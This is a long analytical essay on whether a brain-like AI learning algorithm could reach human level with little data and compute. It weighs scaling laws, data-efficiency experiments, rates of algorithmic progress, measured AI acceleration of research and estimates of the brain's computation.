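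A token of English carries about 4 bits of information, so 40 trillion tokens come to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. On this measure the child receives about 15 times more data than the model.

Most of those bits are repetitive, however. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern calls the raw rate meaningless for this reason, giving the example of sitting in a room and staring at a screen. Gwern notes that attempts to measure the content of an image usually give a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel guesses that all the senses together supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, well below the number a frontier model is trained on.

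Byrnes and Patel both point out that people born blind, or deafblind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. How much this proves depends on how much data they lose. Byrnes believes that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, though he says he didn't check the figure. If he's right, a blind child receives less than a sixth of the information in the text corpus, and sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent. But Patel guesses that the other senses together might supply about as much data as vision does. Blindness would then only halve the data, which makes little difference to any learner. A careful count of the data from touch and hearing would settle this point, but neither writer offers one.

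### What size alone can buy

The human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each one counts as a parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts), the brain is about 15 times larger than Claude Mythos, which is rumoured to have 10 trillion. Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, so the brain's size might explain why people learn from so little data.

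We can work out how much size helps from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that Google DeepMind researchers fitted to over 400 language models in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The software had stopped too early when it fitted the curve, and the published paper had rounded the results too much. With corrected constants the formula is:

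L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the model's size and D is the amount of data. A model is compute-optimal if no other split of the same compute between size and data would give a lower loss. At that point, making the model 1% larger must lower the loss as much as adding 1% more data. So 0.3478 times the size term equals 0.3658 times the data term, which makes the size term 1.05 times the data term and their sum 2.05 times the data term.

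If the model becomes infinitely large, the size term vanishes, and the data term can grow to 2.05 times its original value without raising the loss. Because the data term is inversely proportional to D^0.3658, the amount of data can fall by a factor of 2.05^(1/0.3658), or 7.1. The original constants give 8.5, and Patel, who makes the same argument, rounds the answer to about ten.

The formula also gives the price of a finite increase in size:

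| Size, compared with the compute-optimal model | Data needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.5 times less | 2.9 times more |
| 15 times larger (the brain and Mythos) | 3.9 times less | 3.9 times more |
| 100 times larger | 5.3 times less | 19 times more |
| 1,000 times larger | 6.3 times less | 160 times more |
| Infinitely large | 7.1 times less | Infinite |

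A factor of 3.9 is negligible next to a gap of 400,000. Even an infinitely large model trained on a child's 100 million words would predict text no better than a model with 26 million parameters trained on 710 million words. Training the small model would cost about 25 cents at the reference price.

The saving is larger for a model that starts out too small for its data. Companies often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, mention ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for a compute-optimal model. An infinitely large model could reach the same loss as a model trained at the higher ratio with roughly 160 times less data. The essayist's argument from size works best for small models like these. A Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes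 of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, so its driving network is thousands of times smaller than the driver's brain. That may be part of why it needs billions of miles of driving.

But the formula is not reliable at the scale of a brain, where a child hears about one word for every 1.5 million synapses. It already fails at 0.4 tokens per parameter. A handful of the DeepMind runs at that ratio did up to 70% worse than others with similar compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues left those runs out of their fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the law's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data, but that is a separate question from whether the formula holds when there is very little data.

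Experiments with scarce data suggest that seven is too generous. The formula adds the effects of size and data separately, so a shortage of data should hurt small and large models equally. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that the shortage hurt the larger ones more. *Skaling* (2026) reports a similar result from other collections of training runs. On one of them, a law in which size and data interact predicted the performance of larger models with a third of the Chinchilla law's error. If the interaction holds generally, extra size helps least when a learner has little data, as a child does.

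Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens, about what Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood, and enlarged the model to 1.4 billion parameters, tuning the settings for each size. The curve they fitted levels off at a loss of 3.43, and their largest model was within about 0.04 of that, so with their methods a model the size of a brain would do hardly any better.

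So size explains the gap only if the brain learns by a method that benefits far more from size than language model training does. The essayist suggests that it does, describing the brain's learning procedure as tuned for an enormous network with little data. Such a method might not take many operations. By the same 6 × N × D rule, training a model with 150 trillion parameters once on 100 million words would use 9 × 10²² FLOP, close to Byrnes's figure for twenty years of a brain. Sixteen passes over the words would take about 10²⁴, the essayist's minimum. The obstacle would be memory, because at half a byte each the parameters would fill 75 terabytes, about 3,000 times what an RTX 4090 has.

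All of this measures data by prediction loss, and people are bad at predicting the next word. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to be better at it than humans, yet it couldn't do a human's job. The amount of data needed to reach a given loss may therefore be a poor guide to the amount needed to learn a given skill.

### Paying for data with computation

The simplest way to save data is to repeat it, which takes no extra computation. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a model learns almost as much from up to four passes over the same text as it would from the same total amount of fresh text, with the same number of operations. After about forty passes, more repetition adds very little.

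To save more data than this, researchers have mostly had to use more computation. When Kim and colleagues trained models in the usual way, adding passes over the text or parameters eventually made the models worse, because they memorised the text. The team prevented this by raising weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to about 30 times its usual strength. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). They estimate that the usual method, even with unlimited compute, would need 5.17 times more data to match the best result this approach could reach. Training their largest single model took eight passes over the text and about 1,100 times as many operations as training a compute-optimal model on the same 200 million tokens.

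The method saved more data when the models had already been pretrained on general text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text did better than ordinary training on 73 billion. This suggests that ordinary training wastes much of the data that companies buy, which bears on Patel's complaint about new skills.

qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving. An ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. If the standard model was compute-optimal, it had about 50 million parameters, and a single pass by the ensemble would take 36 times as many operations. Each further pass would add as many again.

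Xu and colleagues showed the model each passage twice, once intact and once with random words blanked out. When added to strong weight decay, this had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much data, but it roughly doubles the computation in each training step.

Yang and colleagues had the model write some of its own training data. They first searched the training documents for pairs on related subjects, then trained a model to write one document in a pair from the other. Given a post about coffee houses in San Diego, for example, it wrote a short essay on espresso machines. The final model trained on 200 billion tokens in total, made up of 75 billion tokens of this synthetic text and repeated passes over 10 billion tokens of real text. Compared with only repeating the real text, adding the synthetic text improved question answering by 42% as much as having 20 times more real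 data would have. In a run five times longer, the figure was 48%.

They describe the comparison as compute-matched, but they matched only the number of tokens in the final run. Generating the synthetic text would add at least an eighth to the shorter run's operations, and the model that wrote it had to be pretrained first. An automated check also found factual errors in 15% of the synthetic documents in the shorter run and 9% in the longer one, compared with 2% of the real documents.

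One recent method saves both data and computation. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on evolving patterns before training them on any language. The patterns appear on a grid of 144 cells, where a small random network determines how each cell changes in response to its neighbours. Every sequence follows a new rule, so the model must infer the rule from earlier patterns to predict the next one. After 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster and ended with up to 6% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A model that began with 1.6 billion tokens of real text did worse, though it had used more compute.

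The essayist accepts that this saves both data and compute but expects such easy gains to run out, after which better sample efficiency will increasingly require extra compute. Lee and colleagues' result is some evidence against that forecast, since nobody knows how many similar tricks remain. Still, the gain is at most 1.6-fold, while Byrnes's argument requires a method that uses thousands of times less compute than today's.

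The methods that use extra compute to learn from less data have also cut the data needed only tenfold, which is one order of magnitude out of the more than five that separate language models from children. If the compute required kept rising as it has for the first factor of ten, a machine that learned language from as few words as a child hears would need far more compute than any company has. But that projection assumes that the brain uses the same methods, and Byrnes thinks it can't. While a person goes over a memory or plays chess in his head, he mostly stops paying attention to the world, so mental practice takes up some of his time. It can't give him a thousand times more experience, as it can for a program that plays imagined games between real ones. One reader suggested that the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes called this implausible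 without giving his full reasons.

If Byrnes is right, the brain gets its sample efficiency from something none of these experiments has tested, so we can infer little from their compute use about how much his unknown algorithm would need. If the unconscious version is right, the brain, like these experiments, makes up for limited data with extra computation, but the total is still no more than a brain can do in twenty years.

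### A proposal to save both

In an essay, Gwern proposes a training method that would need less data and less compute than today's. Gwern suspects that companies are using the wrong method to build a human-like mind, because they train moderately large models on enormous amounts of text in small, careful steps. Gwern would instead train a far larger model for relatively few steps on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, with a very high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). In what Gwern calls catapulting, the large adjustments would keep throwing the model out of solutions that depend on memorising particular examples, until it reached one that captures the general pattern.

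A model trained this way would perform badly until near the end of training and would retain few of its examples. Gwern sees the same combination in people, who generalise well, take many years to mature and forget their early childhood. The poor early performance would explain why developers haven't found the method, since they tend to abandon runs that look bad early.

The final run could be cheap. A model with 10 trillion parameters, trained for one pass over 100 million tokens, would use 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of Byrnes's 2 × 10²². At the reference price, that compute would cost about $14,000. The model wouldn't fit on a gaming card, though. At two bytes per parameter, it would fill the memory of 250 H100s, and training needs several times more memory than that.

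Gwern labels the idea "unlikely", and there is no direct evidence for it yet. Kim and colleagues' results support half of it, because very large models with strong weight decay did get more from a small dataset. But those models used more computation, and the gains from size levelled off early. When a reader cited Patel's calculation as an objection, Gwern replied that the Chinchilla law describes one way of training, which nobody had designed to save data, so it gives only a loose bound on what other methods could do. That is a fair answer to anyone who assumes the factor of seven applies to every training method, but it isn't a reason to expect catapulting to work.

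### The experiment that would decide it

Researchers could test the essayist's prediction against Gwern's by choosing a fixed level of skill and finding the least compute that reaches it from 10 billion words, then from a billion, then from 100 million. The essayist expects the compute to rise as the data shrink, apart from a few early savings. Gwern expects compute and data to fall together if the model and its training steps are large enough. Contests like the one behind *NanoGPT Slowrun* fix the data at 100 million tokens but don't limit compute. To run this test, they would have to count every operation, including those used to train each member of an ensemble and to generate a model's own training text, and they would have to measure skills as well as prediction loss. One entry should be the run Gwern suggests, in which a model with several trillion parameters is trained for a few steps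 at a high, cycling learning rate and then tested on arithmetic and on images designed to fool it.

To test Byrnes's claim, a developer would need to give a learning system about as much video, time in virtual worlds and text as a person gets by eighteen, then teach it several unfamiliar skills, including driving, in as many hours as a person needs. A system that passed after about 10²³ FLOP would prove Byrnes right. If known methods passed, but only with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, learning from little data would take as much compute as the essayist thinks. If every known method failed however much compute it had, Byrnes would be right that an ingredient is missing, but the amount of compute it requires would still be unknown.

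## The case that the first such system would be expensive and later ones cheap

Ryan Greenblatt argues in the comments under Byrnes's essay that the first human-level system might need a giant cluster even if later ones need very little compute. He expects someone to have a worse version of the new method before anyone has a good one, because its inventors won't yet know the most efficient way to do what the brain does, and an inefficient version can still work with enough chips. He therefore expects someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

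Suppose a new method at first needs more compute than anyone's budget allows, and needs less as researchers improve it. Meanwhile, the largest developer's budget is rising, lately about fivefold a year. Whoever owns the most chips can then build the system first, and everyone else has to wait for the requirement to fall further. This only follows if the requirement falls gradually. If it dropped from an impossible amount to 10²² FLOP on the day somebody found the last missing piece, a giant company and a small office could build the system at the same time.

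### A thousandfold handicap

Greenblatt's example is a method 1,000 times less efficient than the human brain. Matching the best human experts would then take 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, although the system would already beat people at a number of specific tasks. A comment in the same discussion puts that lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the figure that follows from Byrnes's assumptions. The first system would therefore need:

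1,000 × (3 × 10²³) = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is a little over half of Grok 4's training compute. It would cost about $690 million at the reference price and take three and a half months on 100,000 H100s, or nearly 3,000 years on Byrnes's ten H100s.

The factor of 1,000 is only an illustration, and a different factor would change the conclusion. With a handicap of 1,000, the system would need about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run of late 2026 probably used 3 to 17 times that much, so the biggest developers could already train such a system. If the handicap were a million, nobody could train the system, and the method would look like a failure until researchers had made it at least 60 times more efficient.

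Even a method as efficient as the brain would need 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take a gaming card 300 years. For ten H100s to finish in about ten weeks, the requirement would have to fall another fifteenfold, to Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP, for a total reduction of 15,000-fold.

### Mixing in imitation

Greenblatt doubts that the early versions would use the new method alone. Developers could combine it with a language model, or train the system on human examples as well as its own experience. A brain never uses 10²⁶ FLOP to imitate the best available data, but he thinks it would probably perform better if it did. Companies that already have the data and the chips could then make a half-finished method useful earlier.

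Byrnes replies that imitation would interfere with learning. A language model trained on Bob's words learns to repeat them, but when a person, Alice, hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. A module in Alice's brain that made her repeat Bob would make it harder for her to learn. Being able to predict what Bob would say does help her, but Byrnes counts that as prediction, not imitation. He expects any system that uses imitation to be no better than a language model, and probably worse.

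Greenblatt thinks that if human data helps the system at all, its progress through the human range will be more gradual, whatever the system is called. He adds that a language model does more than repeat its training data, since training on random code makes it better at programming in many other settings.

Byrnes's example shows that reflexive copying is a bad way to use human data, though it doesn't rule out better ones. Developers have already found one for language models, which imitate first and then learn from results. But this doesn't show that imitation would make up for what an incomplete brain-like algorithm lacks, and nobody has such an algorithm to test.

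Byrnes also compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were decent players until a new method overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this analogy favours his own forecast. Unlike the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, it implies that language models will automate a substantial share of human work, and that the new method will then pass the best humans over a year or two with vast computing resources.

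### How much work would be left

Byrnes thinks the expensive phase would be very short or wouldn't happen. Once the new method does anything impressive that language models can't, he expects it to need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He expects this to take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that goes from the first impressive result to superintelligence within a week. He argues that anything that could keep such a system from superintelligence would also keep it from using language or doing serious intellectual work. He expects researchers to fix the worst inefficiencies before anyone is paying attention, since nobody would wait a year for a training run when a few months of work could make it much faster. If they get stuck, they can look up how the brain solves the problem in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

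Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely. He thinks the slow part will be going from a thousandth of the brain's efficiency to matching it, and he notes that Go programs took years to move through the range of human skill.

Another commenter suggested that the brain might rely on, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution works by small steps, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AI that was very expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled person, and would still have a lot of work ahead. The commenter conceded that one innovation might supply most of the value.

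A reply compared the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine step by step from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position. The reply also said a rat's brain might already contain all the fundamental ideas, in which case a human researcher could scale up by changing one number and buying more chips.

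The argument from evolution shows that partial versions of the brain were useful. But a brain with 15 of the 20 innovations might have helped an animal find food without being able to do any paid intellectual work, however large it was. Greenblatt needs the stronger premise that extra compute can make up for the missing innovations. Extra compute has done this to a remarkable degree for language models, but there is no evidence on whether it can do so for brain-like methods.

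His forecast also requires somebody to pay for the first run. Byrnes points out that it will be hard to attract money or attention to a new method until it does something language models can't. A company would have little reason to spend $690 million on a method that looked worse than its existing product in every smaller test, unless the results improved fast enough with scale to justify the expense.

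### How fast the requirement has fallen for language models

How long the expensive phase lasts depends on how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Language models are the best-studied case. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with extra terms that let data and parameters become more effective each year. It found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, or about 22,000-fold over the period.

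Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Anson Ho, the study's first author, says its model wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. He cites an argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. He also says the higher estimates look strange, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have to be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, although their algorithms aren't very different.

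Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They took a small modern transformer, removed its refinements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most refinements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings suggested a gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scale.

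They concluded that most of the missing progress came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The transformer replaced the LSTM, and the Chinchilla law corrected an earlier rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, these changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Those gains total 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

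The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and Ho objects that results from such small runs may not hold when extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. He still finds the main idea convincing, because other evidence also suggests that some designs scale better than others.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

An invented example shows how an improvement can depend on scale. Suppose that each further level of skill costs an old method 1,000 times more compute, and a new method only 100 times more:

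| Skill level | Old method (FLOP) | New method (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | None |
| 2 | 10²¹ | 10²⁰ | 10-fold |
| 3 | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 100-fold |
| 4 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ | 1,000-fold |

A researcher who runs each experiment overnight on a gaming card can use about 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that scale the old and new methods perform equally well, so the researcher would probably drop the new one. A company that trained both with 10²⁴ FLOP would almost certainly notice the difference. As training compute grew, an observer who compared each year's best model with the old method would also see steady progress, even if nobody had discovered anything since the new method.

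If the next paradigm is like this, large companies have an advantage in finding it as well as using it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that large budgets make up for poor judgement. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat the LSTM at today's scale by enough for somebody to notice.

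However, the two historical cases differ in whether small runs could have revealed the improvement. A modern transformer is already 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM in runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a gaming card performs in half a minute, so a researcher with one card could have seen the advantage. But the error that the Chinchilla law corrected was practically invisible in small runs, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that developers took until 2022 to find it partly because the search required many massive runs. A small team could therefore discover a new kind of learning algorithm and still not know how to use it well at scale.

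Scale dependence also affects how quickly the system would become cheap. While human-level training still took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one good discovery could cut the requirement by a very large factor. Each later discovery would apply to a smaller training run and so cut the requirement by a smaller factor. Gundlach and colleagues' figures suggest that training efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP improved only about 20-fold in more than a decade. One analysis of a public contest to train a model the size of GPT-2 puts the efficiency gain at about 1.6-fold a year. Reducing the requirement from a modest cluster to a handful of chips could be the slowest stage.

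### Whether early versions are really so wasteful

Byrnes reads the same record as evidence against a long expensive phase. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he describes two schools of thought. One holds that researchers who try something new in machine learning soon get close to the best efficiency their hardware and data allow. The other expects thousands of person-years of small improvements that add up to orders of magnitude. Byrnes belongs to the first, and his estimate that the core algorithm has improved only about tenfold since the transformer is his main support for it. (He had said three- to fivefold until readers listed techniques he'd left out.)

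As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from a better learning algorithm, 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips more efficiently and 8-fold from better data. He chose the factors to fit the total and says he didn't check them in detail, so this shows only that his account is possible. Only the algorithm and the data reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

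He expects even less of this for a brain-like system. It wouldn't depend on a training corpus, so better data would hardly matter, and researchers could test improvements quickly because its runs would be small. If an early version needed only ten times more compute than a mature one, the first run would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $460,000, which thousands of organisations could afford.

But the tenfold figure depends on starting the count at the transformer. Researchers had already been training neural networks on text for many years, and measured from the LSTM, the total gain at 2023 budgets is over 3,000-fold. Greenblatt's factor of 1,000 therefore seems ordinary if the LSTM counts as an early, inefficient version of today's language models, whereas if the transformer counts as the real invention, the method was nearly efficient from the start. The first working brain-like system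 might resemble either the LSTM or the transformer in this respect.

### Catching up with a system that already exists

Benchmark scores suggest much faster progress than prediction loss does. One analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025 tracked the least training compute anyone had used to reach each level of a general capability index. That minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level and nearly 60-fold a year in a weighted average.

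A reader objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 drove the result, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The analyst removed both models and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the reader withdrew that point. Other problems remain. The rates for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, developers have often trained newer models for the benchmarks, and reasoning models get part of their performance from compute used after training. In the same discussion, the analyst and the reader both accepted that the rate was well above threefold. Ho's best guess in his Epoch AI review is tenfold a year for all training, including the stages after pretraining, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

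The high rates apply to developers who are catching up, and they can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. The first human-level system might similarly let other developers train later ones with little compute, provided they could get its outputs. But distillation might not be enough for the kind of system Byrnes has in mind, because a model that learns to copy its answers might not gain its ability to keep learning.

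Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson found the same pattern in 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). Large training runs reached new levels of performance first, and much smaller runs reached them later. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Below the frontier, the compute needed for a modest score on a knowledge test fell 50-fold among the major developers in about two years, and close to 8,000-fold when they included small developers.

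Their figure for the frontier is probably too high. They assume that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 60 times Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵. Using Epoch AI's figure, the best model's compute would have grown about 80-fold over the period instead of 5,000-fold, and this growth would explain roughly 60% of the improvement instead of all of it. They repeated the analysis without the estimates from that source and still found that scale mattered most.

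The rates imply very different lengths for the expensive phase:

| Rate of progress | Fall per year | Years to fall 1,000-fold | Years to fall 15,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-sized models in a public contest | 1.6-fold | 15 | 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction | 2.1-fold | 9 | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 7 | 9 |
| Ho's guess for all training | 10-fold | 3 | 4 |
| Catching up, median | 16-fold | 2.5 | 3.5 |
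| Catching up, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.7 | 2.3 |

If the handicap is near 1,000, Greenblatt's "more than a year" is a cautious forecast, because every rate in the table gives a longer wait than that. For the wait to fall within Byrnes's limit of two years, the handicap would have to be much smaller, or progress faster than almost any of these measurements show. At tenfold a year, removing a handicap of 100 would take two years.

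All these figures come from systems that learn by imitation. Ho and colleagues summarise the closest evidence for other methods, a study which found that the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots doubled every 5 to 18 months. Some of that gain came from model-based methods, which can learn from less experience by using more computation, so the compute needed may have fallen more slowly than the experience needed.

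### AI that speeds up the research

The rates in the table come mostly from a time when people did nearly all the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since measured how much AI is changing this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports, though the most important contributions still needed people.

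The expensive phase could shorten by a factor of more than 1.9. Suppose that half of the earlier improvement came from growing compute and half from better methods. If compute contributes as much as before, methods must now be improving 2.8 times as fast for overall improvement to be 1.9 times as fast. At that pace, a thousandfold fall in the compute needed would take about two and a half years, compared with seven at Ho and colleagues' rate. The even split is an assumption, but under any split, methods have sped up more than scores have.

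METR's caveats weaken this evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement, that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and that the true acceleration could be between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work and had little confidence in that conclusion.

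Greenblatt had expected a much smaller speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With the larger figure, the events in his argument happen in the same order but closer together. The time between them would shrink further if the first such system took over much of the research, as he expects.

Experiments could still hold the researchers back. If each full-scale trial cost hundreds of millions of dollars, even a very fast researcher could afford only a few and would have to choose them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well AI chooses experiments. Each of its eight tasks gives a model a research problem, for which it designs experiments and interprets the results. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the experimental compute counts as twice as good. By this measure,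 the best models have become twice as good about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

A year at that pace would make experimental compute go 16 times further. The problem is already chosen in each task, so the result applies better to making a known method more efficient than to inventing a new one. If it carries over to new kinds of learning algorithm, AI would shorten the period when such systems need the most compute, without necessarily making that period start much sooner. But TasteVal's tasks are typical of current AI research, which has been written about extensively, and the models would have much less text to draw on when working with an unfamiliar method.

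### An observation that would separate the two forecasts

In one sense, Greenblatt's forecast is already coming true. Language models trained on giant clusters do a growing share of AI research, and nobody can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. This isn't evidence against Byrnes's view, which is about a different kind of system.

The size of the first successful run wouldn't show how much compute the method needs either. A company that discovered a method that needs little compute might well run it on 100,000 chips because it already had them. To find out whether the chips were necessary, researchers would have to train smaller versions of the first next-paradigm system that does valuable intellectual work no language model can do, using 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

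If Greenblatt is right, the smaller versions would fail at that work, and a year later, after several rounds of improvement, the least compute that succeeds would still be far above 10²² FLOP. Versions that include human examples would also become useful sooner. If Byrnes is right, a version with about 10²² or 10²³ FLOP would do the work almost as soon as any version could, and adding human examples wouldn't help. A result in between is quite possible. If the least compute needed started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell to 10²² within six months, the first system would have cost about $2 million. Greenblatt would then be right that the first system needs much more compute than later ones, but wrong that it needs a giant cluster.

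## How much computation the brain and its evolution used

Greenblatt's handicap is a multiple of the computation in a human lifetime, and Byrnes's estimate is roughly that computation with no handicap. Both depend on how fast the brain computes. Researchers estimate this speed as the number of operations per second a computer would need to do what the brain does. They can't look it up as they could for a chip, because neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers.

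*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is an unusually thorough attempt to answer the question in its title. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He compares the task to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only bridge you can inspect is made of steel. You might learn that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not the smallest number that would work.

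### From synapses to operations per second

His main method follows the signals between neurons. A neuron fires by sending a short electrical pulse, called a spike, down its output fibre. At each synapse it reaches, the spike releases chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down, and if that voltage gets high enough, the next neuron fires too. The core of the estimate is a multiplication:

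number of synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

The brain has around 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for every neuron to fire that fast. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and he estimated the average for the cortex at 0.16. Recordings from living brains often give higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

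The FLOP per signal is much less certain. In the simplest model, a signal adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. A more detailed model follows the signal's effect as it rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, which takes about 40 FLOP. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100, to allow for anything he missed. Multiplying the FLOP per signal by the number of signals per second gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

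A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. The cost depends on how much detail the model of a neuron needs:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, as in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electric currents | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
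| Deep network trained to mimic one cortical neuron | 10 million | 1 ms | 10²¹ |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary. The last row comes from a 2020 study in which researchers needed a seven-layer network to predict the output of one very detailed simulated neuron. Carlsmith takes this as a hint of hidden complexity but doesn't raise his range, since the researchers thought a smaller network might be enough. Also, a system can take a lot of computation to predict, as a hurricane does, without being able to do that much useful computation itself.

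Learning adds at most another 100 FLOP per signal. Training a neural network in the usual way only about doubles the computation needed to run it, so this allowance is generous if the brain does anything similar. He estimates that slower chemical signals and non-neuronal cells add little, so the total stays between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with a central estimate of about 10¹⁵. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's work, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

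The matching ranges for signals, firing and learning don't confirm one another, because Carlsmith began with one FLOP per signal and then checked that a margin of about a hundredfold would cover the rest. He also counts computation at a synapse only when a signal arrives. A program that had to update every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

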